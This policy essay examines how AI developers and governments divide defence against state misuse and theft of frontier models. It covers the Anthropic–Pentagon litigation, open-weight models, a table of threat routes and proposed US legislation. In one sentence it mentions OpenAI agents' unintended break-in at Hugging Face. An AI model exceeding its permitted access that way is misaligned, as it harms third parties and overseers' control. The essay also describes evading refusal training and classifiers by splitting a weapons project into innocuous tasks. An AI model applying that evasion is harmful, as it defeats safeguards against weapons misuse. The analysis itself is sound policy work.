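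Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It has won in one and lost in the other. In California, Judge Lin suspended one designation in March and ruled it unlawful in August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She wrote that an "empty invocation of national security" did not entitle officials to punish their critics, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. She also pointed out that the Pentagon had kept seeking a deal with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it really considered the company a saboteur.

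The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the department from doing work it considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*).

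Two articles on the legal site Lawfare give Anthropic some grounds to hope for a rehearing. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their ruling, while Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) counts three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had sided with the executive, and expects a rehearing. The court had not decided whether to grant one when Morse wrote on 20 November.

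By then the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. 정 (2026) writes in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of a BBC report, that this took about two months longer than planned because so many military systems contained the model. The Pentagon meanwhile expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

### Who may limit what the military does

Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, summarized the government's case in April when he said that military authority belongs to the "Commander-in-Chief and Department of War, not a tech company". Voters choose the president, and Congress pays for the armed forces and can forbid particular weapons, but Anthropic is unelected. If each supplier could set its own rules of war, a commander would have to check each supplier's contract before using its equipment. When the Washington court refused in April to suspend the label, it weighed a "relatively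 contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing how the military gets AI during an active conflict.

Anthropic answers that it was only declining to sell something. Its lawyer told the court that if Claude does not meet the government's needs, the government can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The legal blog Notice & Comment also notes that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement, but invoked a rarely used law instead. A developer may also know better than a general how often its model makes mistakes, which matters a lot if the model is choosing targets. And requiring surveillance to be lawful is a weak limit, because lawmakers wrote much of the law before a machine could read everyone's messages.

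These positions conflict less than they seem to, because refusing to supply a model is different from keeping control of it after the sale. Katsas was worried about control. A military that depends on a model has good reason to fear that the supplier will change it during a war, and that fear would justify switching to another supplier. The same fear is a weaker reason to bar every other contractor from using Claude in defence work. A company that refuses a sale leaves the elected government free to do whatever the law allows with another company's product, which is roughly what happened here.

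The dispute complicates the view that a developer can leave misuse by every state to "the government". If the Pentagon is the user whose conduct is in question, it would have to police itself. It has had its own directive on autonomous weapons since 2012, but it can rewrite that directive.

Congress and the courts are better candidates. Congress could ban certain uses of AI, judges could enforce the ban, and both are independent enough of the Pentagon to make the handoff meaningful. So far neither has taken the job. The two courts have ruled on whether Hegseth could apply the label, not on what the military may do with a model.

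The dispute also gives a developer reason to be careful about relying on its own government for protection from foreign spies. Such help requires trust, since officials may need to see the company's staff files and security plans. Hegseth cut Anthropic off within days of its refusal, and the Energy Department then reviewed the contracts that included its work on nuclear safeguards. But CAISI's testing agreement survived, and Anthropic still worked closely with the NSA on the cryptography findings that autumn.

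### When the developer's own state is the one others fear

A Chinese developer worried about American spies has a government willing to protect it. China's security services are powerful and have strong reasons to keep a leading Chinese model out of the NSA's hands. In that respect, the argument for leaving state-level threats to governments is at least as strong in China as in the United States.

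Leaving the job to government works much less well when the Chinese state itself is misusing the AI. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with national intelligence work. A Chinese company that discovered a military laboratory among its customers could hardly expect the authorities to support closing the account.

Other Chinese rules make the state an examiner. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. Inspectors can ask them to explain where their training data came from. Regulators use this system largely to control what models say to Chinese users.

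China also has documents that look more like Western frontier safety frameworks. In 2024 a national standards committee published an AI safety governance framework that covers the misuse of AI for weapons and divides duties among developers, service providers and users. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework that sets red lines for risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. Neither these documents nor the 2023 rules make any public body responsible for stopping the Chinese army from using a Chinese model.

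American law can also compel companies to help intelligence agencies, for example by handing over foreigners' messages. But an American company can challenge the government in public. Anthropic sued the defence secretary, and 149 former judges joined a brief supporting it. A Chinese developer that refused the army would have far less protection.

That difference does little for people outside the United States. Anthropic's contract ruled out mass surveillance "of Americans", so that clause did not protect people in Brazil or Pakistan who fear the NSA. A Chinese reader could also point out that a former NSA director sits on OpenAI's board. The same government can look like a protector or a threat depending on where a person lives, and frontier models have users and victims almost everywhere.

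A developer that took this seriously would judge users by what they are trying to do, whichever country they work for. Anthropic's recommendations to the whole industry come close to this, because they cover users backed by top-tier states and make no exception for the United States.

### Models that nobody can recall

A state can avoid all these arguments by downloading an open-weight model. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for processing military intelligence. Meta's terms forbade military use, and the company called this use unauthorised, but it had no account to close. The same problem arose in two cases from Anthropic's 2026 misuse report, in which a Chinese military researcher and the builder of Mali's phone surveillance system could continue their work with models running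 on local machines.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer apply safeguards, and the government has none to take over. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The Commerce Department's June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect at once because Anthropic ran both models on machines it could control. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, the directive would have changed almost nothing.

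American export rules generally don't cover software that its owner has already published. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the rule exempted open ones. The Trump administration dropped it that May. A stricter rule would still bind only people within reach of American law. Z.ai publishes its GLM models from China. The US government can test them, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but can't withdraw them.

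Controls on sales of advanced computer chips are more promising. Running a large model for thousands of analysts or hacking agents takes a lot of hardware, so a government that restricts chip sales can limit how widely a hostile state uses a model it has downloaded. The controls do much less against a weapons laboratory with a few dozen scientists, which may need only a handful of machines. They probably help most before a model exists, by slowing down the people who would train it.

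Not publishing a model is the only safeguard that covers every later user. An American developer that joins the government's voluntary pre-release review could ask for advice on whether to publish, at least about hacking. Otherwise the developer decides alone. If it publishes the model and then says that hostile states are the government's problem, it leaves the government to deal with the consequences of the developer's decision. Governments could still prepare for attacks with the model by repairing vulnerable software or improving disease surveillance, but they could no longer keep anyone from having it.

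There is still a good case for publishing model weights. The June directive also cut off any foreign hospitals and ministries that were using the two models for defence, and Washington cannot do that to a downloaded model. For a small country that distrusts both the United States and China, an open-weight model may be the only capable one that neither can switch off. This argument is strongest for models that would add little to what a state programme can already do, and it becomes harder to accept as models improve.

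### People with no institute to protect them

When the British institute finds a way round Claude's safeguards and Anthropic closes it, everyone benefits, including people in countries that have never tested a model. But a warning about a particular attack helps only if somebody in the target country receives it and acts on it.

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of AI safety institutes. Kenya was the only African member. Ukraine, Taiwan and Mali, where state users of Claude had some of their targets in 2026, were not members.

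These places may need people who can act on a developer's warning more than they need a safety institute. Ukraine's cyber defenders have years of experience against Russian hackers and could use a warning straight away. A poorer country may have a few officials who handle computer emergencies for the whole government, and they might get little use from an American company's report on model misuse. In either case the developer has to decide whom to contact, and companies have published little about how they decide.

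The Malian case is worse because the surveillance system was for the country's own intelligence service. A Malian dissident can't expect the government to stop it. The dissident can't vote in American elections either, and American officials may have higher priorities than phone surveillance in Mali. People inside Iran face the same problem with the Iranian operator who wanted malware to use against them. A developer has no suitable government to hand these cases to, so the victims depend on the company noticing the misuse and closing the account, and on no equally good model being available elsewhere.

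### Developers that stop treating each other as threats

One idea in Anthropic's policy avoids the need to choose a single government. In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends that developers of the most capable models defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside "a credible industry-wide safety regime". Members of the regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights.

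Suppose two rival developers had to meet the same safety standard, and outside inspectors checked both. If one stole the other's weights, it would still have to run the model behind proper safeguards. The theft would hurt the victim's business but endanger the public much less, and each company could worry less about the other. Companies from countries that distrust each other could join the regime, because membership would depend on what a company does rather than where it is based.

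Governments might take the weights too. If a Chinese developer joined the regime but China's intelligence services did not, those services could demand a copy from the developer. An American developer's partners might have the same fear about Washington. The regime would have to bind governments as well as companies to deal with the threats that matter most here, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it could. It does say that national rules should use similar standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom, and that independent auditors could review safety arguments in the meantime.

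No existing arrangement is suited to the job. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 came from both sides of the main political divide, including China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. But the commitments are voluntary and have no inspectors, and in September 2026 American agencies listed Z.ai among the companies copying American models without permission. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers largely choose which state attackers to plan for. The White House Accord covers six American companies, and their outside auditors are not due until the end of December.

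The clause is only a recommendation, so it doesn't relax anyone's security today. Even if the Accord became strict enough to qualify, its members would gain little. They could stop guarding their weights against each other, but they would still have to guard them against the thieves they fear most, who work for governments that haven't signed it.

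## Which state threats are left uncovered, and proposals for covering them

Even if developers agreed to a strict safety regime, they would still face governments that had not joined it. Some routes those governments could take are better defended than others. The table shows the state of these defences in December 2026, mostly for the United States, where most of these developers have their headquarters. It counts only public commitments and actions, so it would omit any agency secretly helping a developer.

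| Route | What developers cover | What a government covers | What neither covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by a targeted attack | Defences against criminals, at or just below SL3 at OpenAI and Anthropic, and limits that slow a more capable thief | Advice, warnings, and prosecution afterwards | A defence that reliably stops a state's ordinary operations, and an official who answers for a theft |
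| Recruited insider | Two-person approval, monitoring of staff and in-house counterintelligence, though Anthropic still excludes sophisticated insiders | The FBI catches and prosecutes spies, and the NSA is considering clearances for code-breaking staff | Checks of job applicants against intelligence files |
| Front accounts | Account checks, classifiers and bans | Tests of models and their safeguards, and vetting of the first users of GPT-5.6 | Vetting of later users, and any visible follow-up after a ban |
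| State weapons programme | Classifiers aimed mainly at novices and known weapons, and bans for weapons work that developers notice | Help from NNSA with one company's nuclear classifier, and tests for biological and chemical dangers | Reliable detection of experts whose requests look like ordinary science or purchasing |
| Distillation | Account closures, and answers that hide or rewrite the model's reasoning | An advisory that named six Chinese companies | A way to stop a small campaign, or to control what a state does with the copy |
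| Open-weight models | The decision whether to publish | Tests of some published models, and chip export controls that limit large-scale use | Any safeguard on copies that people have already downloaded |

Developers do nearly all the daily work, while governments mostly advise, test and prosecute. Some of the gaps in the last column would be harder to close than others. No agency has taken on checking AI engineers against intelligence files, but one could probably start within months. Better protection against theft would take years and a lot of money, so a company in a race has reason to put it off. Nobody can put safeguards on a model once it has been downloaded.

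### Why a shared exclusion matters more than one company's

Developers' frameworks tend to leave out well-resourced attackers such as states. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, surveyed its members' frameworks and found that, on weapons of mass destruction, they focus particularly on models that would let "less-resourced actors" do what only a few well-resourced ones could do before. This focus is sensible because developers wrote the frameworks for harms that a model makes newly possible. The Forum also mentions highly skilled attackers who might use a model to develop new biological weapons, so the exclusion isn't total.

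A weakness at one company can also spread to others. Some developers judge a model by how much danger it adds to what is already available. If a rival releases a similar model with poor safeguards, the next model adds less danger by this measure, and its developer can justify poor safeguards as well. The Forum calls this "risk creep".

Some simple arithmetic shows what a shared exclusion does. All the numbers that follow are invented for illustration, and nobody has published real ones.

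Suppose a developer has three layers of defence against misuse, such as refusal training, a classifier and account checks, and each independently stops 90% of novice attempts. A novice then has a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, chance of getting past all three. If each layer stops a state team only 20% of the time, the team has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, chance. A developer that tested only novice attacks could accurately report that its defences stop 99.9% of them, even though a state team would get through about half the time.

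Eight layers of the same quality would still let the state team through 17% of the time, and it would take 31 to cut its chances to the novice's 0.1%. A developer that wants to stop states therefore has to build layers that are more effective against them.

Real layers are also unlikely to be independent. Someone who splits a weapons project into ordinary-looking tasks may get past both the refusal training and the classifier with the same trick, so the chance that every layer fails is higher than multiplying their individual failure rates suggests.

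A developer could reply that novices are far more numerous. If 1,000 novices and one state team each try once, the expected number of successes is about one among the novices and 0.5 for the state team. That is a fair argument for putting novices first, but it doesn't justify ignoring the state team, which can also try again. Three independent attempts would raise its chance of succeeding at least once from 50% to 88%.

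The risk of theft is larger across several companies than at any one of them. Suppose five developers have equally good models, and each independently has a 50% chance of withstanding a state that tries to steal its weights. The state needs to steal only one model. If it attacks all five developers, the chance that they all withstand it is 0.5^5, or about 3%.

If four of the developers had a 90% chance of holding and the fifth had a 50% chance, all five would hold about 33% of the time. If each had a 90% chance, all five would hold 59% of the time. In this example, one company's exclusion lowers the chance that all five hold by 26 percentage points, and the same exclusion at all five lowers it by 56.

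The same calculation supports Anthropic's complaint that it can't solve the problem alone. If one of the five developers made its security perfect while the others each still had a 50% chance of holding, the probability that all five hold would rise only from 3% to 6%. A rule that raised every developer's chance to 90% would bring that probability to 59%.

The example exaggerates the state's advantage in some ways. When one developer has a clear lead, its security matters most, because stealing from a rival yields a worse model. A state that can run only a few top-priority operations might also not attack all five developers. If several developers rely on the same cloud company, their defenses will more often hold or fail together, which raises the chance that all five hold, but a single break-in could then yield several models.

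It is also harder to notice that state attackers have been left out when every developer leaves them out. The omission looks like normal practice, and a regulator or journalist can't point to a rival that does cover them and ask why the others don't. No company finds out what a proper defence would cost, either.

### What a president or an agency could do

Any plan to close these gaps has to settle who decides which attackers to prepare for, who runs the controls, who pays, and who is liable when the controls fail.

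On 30 November 2026, Feldman and colleagues recommended eight steps to the president. Under their proposal, Washington would decide which attackers matter, and companies would presumably still run most of the controls. The main advantage is speed, since a president can order the NSA or the FBI to start work immediately. Funding and liability are harder to settle by presidential order, because Congress controls spending and a new right to sue normally needs a statute.

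Presidential action may not last, as the fate of President Biden's 2024 promise to AI companies showed, and it often can't bind companies. President Trump's national security memorandum directs agencies to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced AI, according to ThreatBeat's *Closing the Frontier AI Gap*. More may follow, because the memorandum also calls for a joint AI security strategy, which the national security adviser must review before publication, as Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* explains. But a company can decline to take part if it thinks the security measures would slow its research too much.

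Public help to reach Security Level 5 would give companies better tools while leaving them in charge of their own defences. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo builds on RAND's report on model weights, which he helped to write, and proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, with support across all four. The programme would protect AI systems from the overwhelming majority of attackers and give the government and industry the option of stopping the most capable states if that became strategically important.

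According to the version that IFP published online, a leading AI company's software can run to billions of lines of code, much of it from elsewhere, and a flaw in any part might let an intruder in. Under the proposal, an NSA centre that specialises in checking software would work with the agency's cyber security staff and CISA to improve the techniques for finding such flaws, and would share these techniques with AI and cloud companies.

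Under a programme like this, government experts would largely decide what level of threat to defend against, using RAND's scale, and companies would run the controls. Taxpayers would presumably pay for the research, and liability would not change. No single company has much reason to pay for inventing tamper-proof hardware that its rivals will also use, which is a good answer to people who object to subsidising some of the best-funded companies in the world. A more serious objection is that the programme would be voluntary, so developers could accept the free tools and still refuse the measures that slow their research.

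Classified threat briefings and security clearances would address the insider gap most directly. Feith's *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* explains how the gap arose. During the Cold War, and even after 2001, much of America's most sensitive technology was in government laboratories, military sites and a fairly small group of defence companies, where counterintelligence officers knew to look for spies. A very large share now belongs to private firms, including AI laboratories. Feith expects Chinese intelligence to target these firms and wants American agencies to focus on them too.

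Rosen and Covino propose in *After Mythos* that the NSA extend its existing industry partnership to AI developers to work together on detecting threats. Developers would probably welcome this. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists access to classified intelligence among the federal capabilities that no private company can replicate, along with secure computing environments and expertise in weapons.

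In this arrangement, the government would describe the threat and pay for intelligence collection, while the company would run and pay for the controls. Liability would not formally change, but a company that ignored a specific warning would find it harder to claim the attack was unforeseeable.

Staff checks are more contentious because many leading researchers are foreign citizens. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, recommend vetting people according to risk, and argue that American laboratories could then protect national security while still recruiting the world's best researchers. A company could, for example, ask for deep checks on the few people with access to model weights and ordinary checks on everyone else. A rule excluding foreigners might send some very good researchers to competitors abroad.

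Closer ties with the security services also have political drawbacks. In *Locked Down*, Leicht thinks that recent moves by laboratories and the administration, though not malicious and often partly reversed, keep pushing towards more control over information and more concentrated power. After the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, a developer might also worry that officials would withdraw clearances from a company that annoyed them.

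The Trump administration's unpublished framework for AI models could also affect allies. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, asks whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK AI Security Institute could lose access to the next model.

### Binding standards and the bills in Congress

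All the measures so far depend on companies choosing to cooperate. In a study of how the US government might promote better security at AI developers, RAND points to competitive pressure as a problem for voluntary commitments. A mandatory security standard would address that problem. The government would decide which attackers developers must defend against, and developers would run the controls and pay for them, probably passing some of the cost to customers. A company that fell short could face a fine or lose permission to operate. This is roughly how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats reactor operators.

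A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund made a similar request to the Senate in September 2026. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the groups insist that the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards, and that audits should be mandatory and independent. But the letter is mainly about AI systems escaping human control, and the Senate could probably meet its minimum demands without requiring any particular defence against a foreign intelligence service.

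The main objection to a mandatory standard is that somebody has to enforce it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises this objection to OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation, which would give CAISI a central role in evaluating models. The requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. OpenAI also assumes that a new industry of private assessors will appear, but a government team might be quicker and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories. The institute considers liability the hardest part to define, because OpenAI states it as a single principle that lawmakers would still have to turn into a workable rule.

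By early December 2026 Congress had three serious bills before it. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

They consider the strongest proposal to be the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. The government would set safety standards, and its evaluators would work inside AI companies, testing models before the companies used them internally or released them. Developers would run the safeguards. Public money would presumably pay the evaluators' salaries unless Congress charged the companies a fee.

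The evaluators' early access could matter a lot for state threats, because a model becomes worth stealing before its release. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. CAISI could use that power to make every American developer wait until its security had caught up with its models, which would remove much of the argument that a careful company only falls behind its competitors by pausing.

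The draft's liability rule fits state threats less well. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. It is much less clear that the rule would apply when a foreign state steals a model and uses it to carry out an attack, because the thief would intend the model's actions.

Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is delay. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. For comparison, AI models took about eight months to progress from the UK AI Security Institute's small test network to its hardest one.

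Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the checking, probably at the developers' expense. Hashim and colleagues compare the act to writing the Trump administration's current approach into law. It could help against front accounts and distillation, since a regulator could refuse approval until a developer improved its account checks.

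The bill would help much less against theft. The Cipher Brief argues that unreleased models are particularly valuable targets for China, because some will be future products and others will be specialised systems for AI research. The research systems might never need approval. Liability is also uncertain, because if a state misused an approved model, the developer could cite the approval in its defence.

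Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verification organisations, but contains no binding federal safety standards. Unless the regulator used its power to block a model, developers would probably still decide which attackers to prepare for, and verifiers might check them only against that choice. Developers would run the controls and presumably pay for the checks. The bill's greatest advantage may be that it might pass because it requires less.

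Even that is uncertain. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, lists three Republicans and three Democrats behind the original bill in July. The Foundation for American Innovation supported that version, which would have given federal rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure precedence over new state laws. Obernolte, who led the original with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised bill. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act currently has a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy.

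In October, *Politico* published a leaked discussion draft of Anthropic's own bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is now. If the bill is that weak, it would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that state-level security is too much for one company.

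*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper, deals with theft more directly. It proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The agencies would publish the levels within six months, modelling them on the government's existing classifications for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

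Teams of federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to buildings and models, and would test whether each model's safeguards match its risk and protect it "from theft and misuse". They would examine only national security matters, not business decisions or content moderation.

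Under this plan, companies could no longer choose which attackers to defend against, because the required safeguards would depend on how dangerous the model was. Companies would still run the controls. The paper doesn't settle who would pay for the examiners. Its liability rules cover only AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, where companies could face penalties for hiding serious risks, recklessly ignoring warnings or misrepresenting their systems. A company that lost the weights of an ordinary commercial model to a foreign state would not clearly be liable.

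The plan would need many more skilled people than the government now has working on AI, and CAISI is already short of money. Unlike most bank examiners, the plan's examiners would need to understand how to protect model weights from the Chinese military. They would also be a security risk, because a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit one to gain full access to several developers' models. The government would therefore have to vet its own staff at least as carefully as it wants companies to vet theirs.

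Even so, this paper comes closest to meeting the tests for an accepted handoff on theft, because named agencies would set the standard and federal staff would have the access to check compliance. Congress would still need to give the agencies legal powers and money. Examiners would also work much better with classified threat briefings, because they can't judge whether a defence is good enough without knowing what foreign services can do.

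### Gaps that rules for American developers would leave

The proposals do least about distillation and open-weight models. Just Security argues that the US government has its own security interest in distillation, because China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces could give its military the copied abilities. It also accepts that outsiders can't easily measure how much a copying campaign gains. A shared rule on checking customers' identities would close some of the routes that copiers switch between, but it would also burden many honest customers.

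A US regulator with the power to block releases could stop an American developer, but not a Chinese one, from publishing a dangerous model's weights. One speaker at a 2026 House hearing warned that Chinese open-weight models are free to download, cost a fraction as much to run, and are good enough for most of what an ordinary business needs (Tech Policy Press, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Strict rules on American open-weight models might push even more users towards Chinese ones.

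Once a dangerous model is public, governments can only prepare for attacks that use it. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* suggests that the Department of Homeland Security should lead preparations for emergencies caused by malicious use of AI, because it already coordinates the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure. The department is suited to the job in principle, but it would have to rely heavily on CISA for cyber attacks, and job cuts have weakened CISA.
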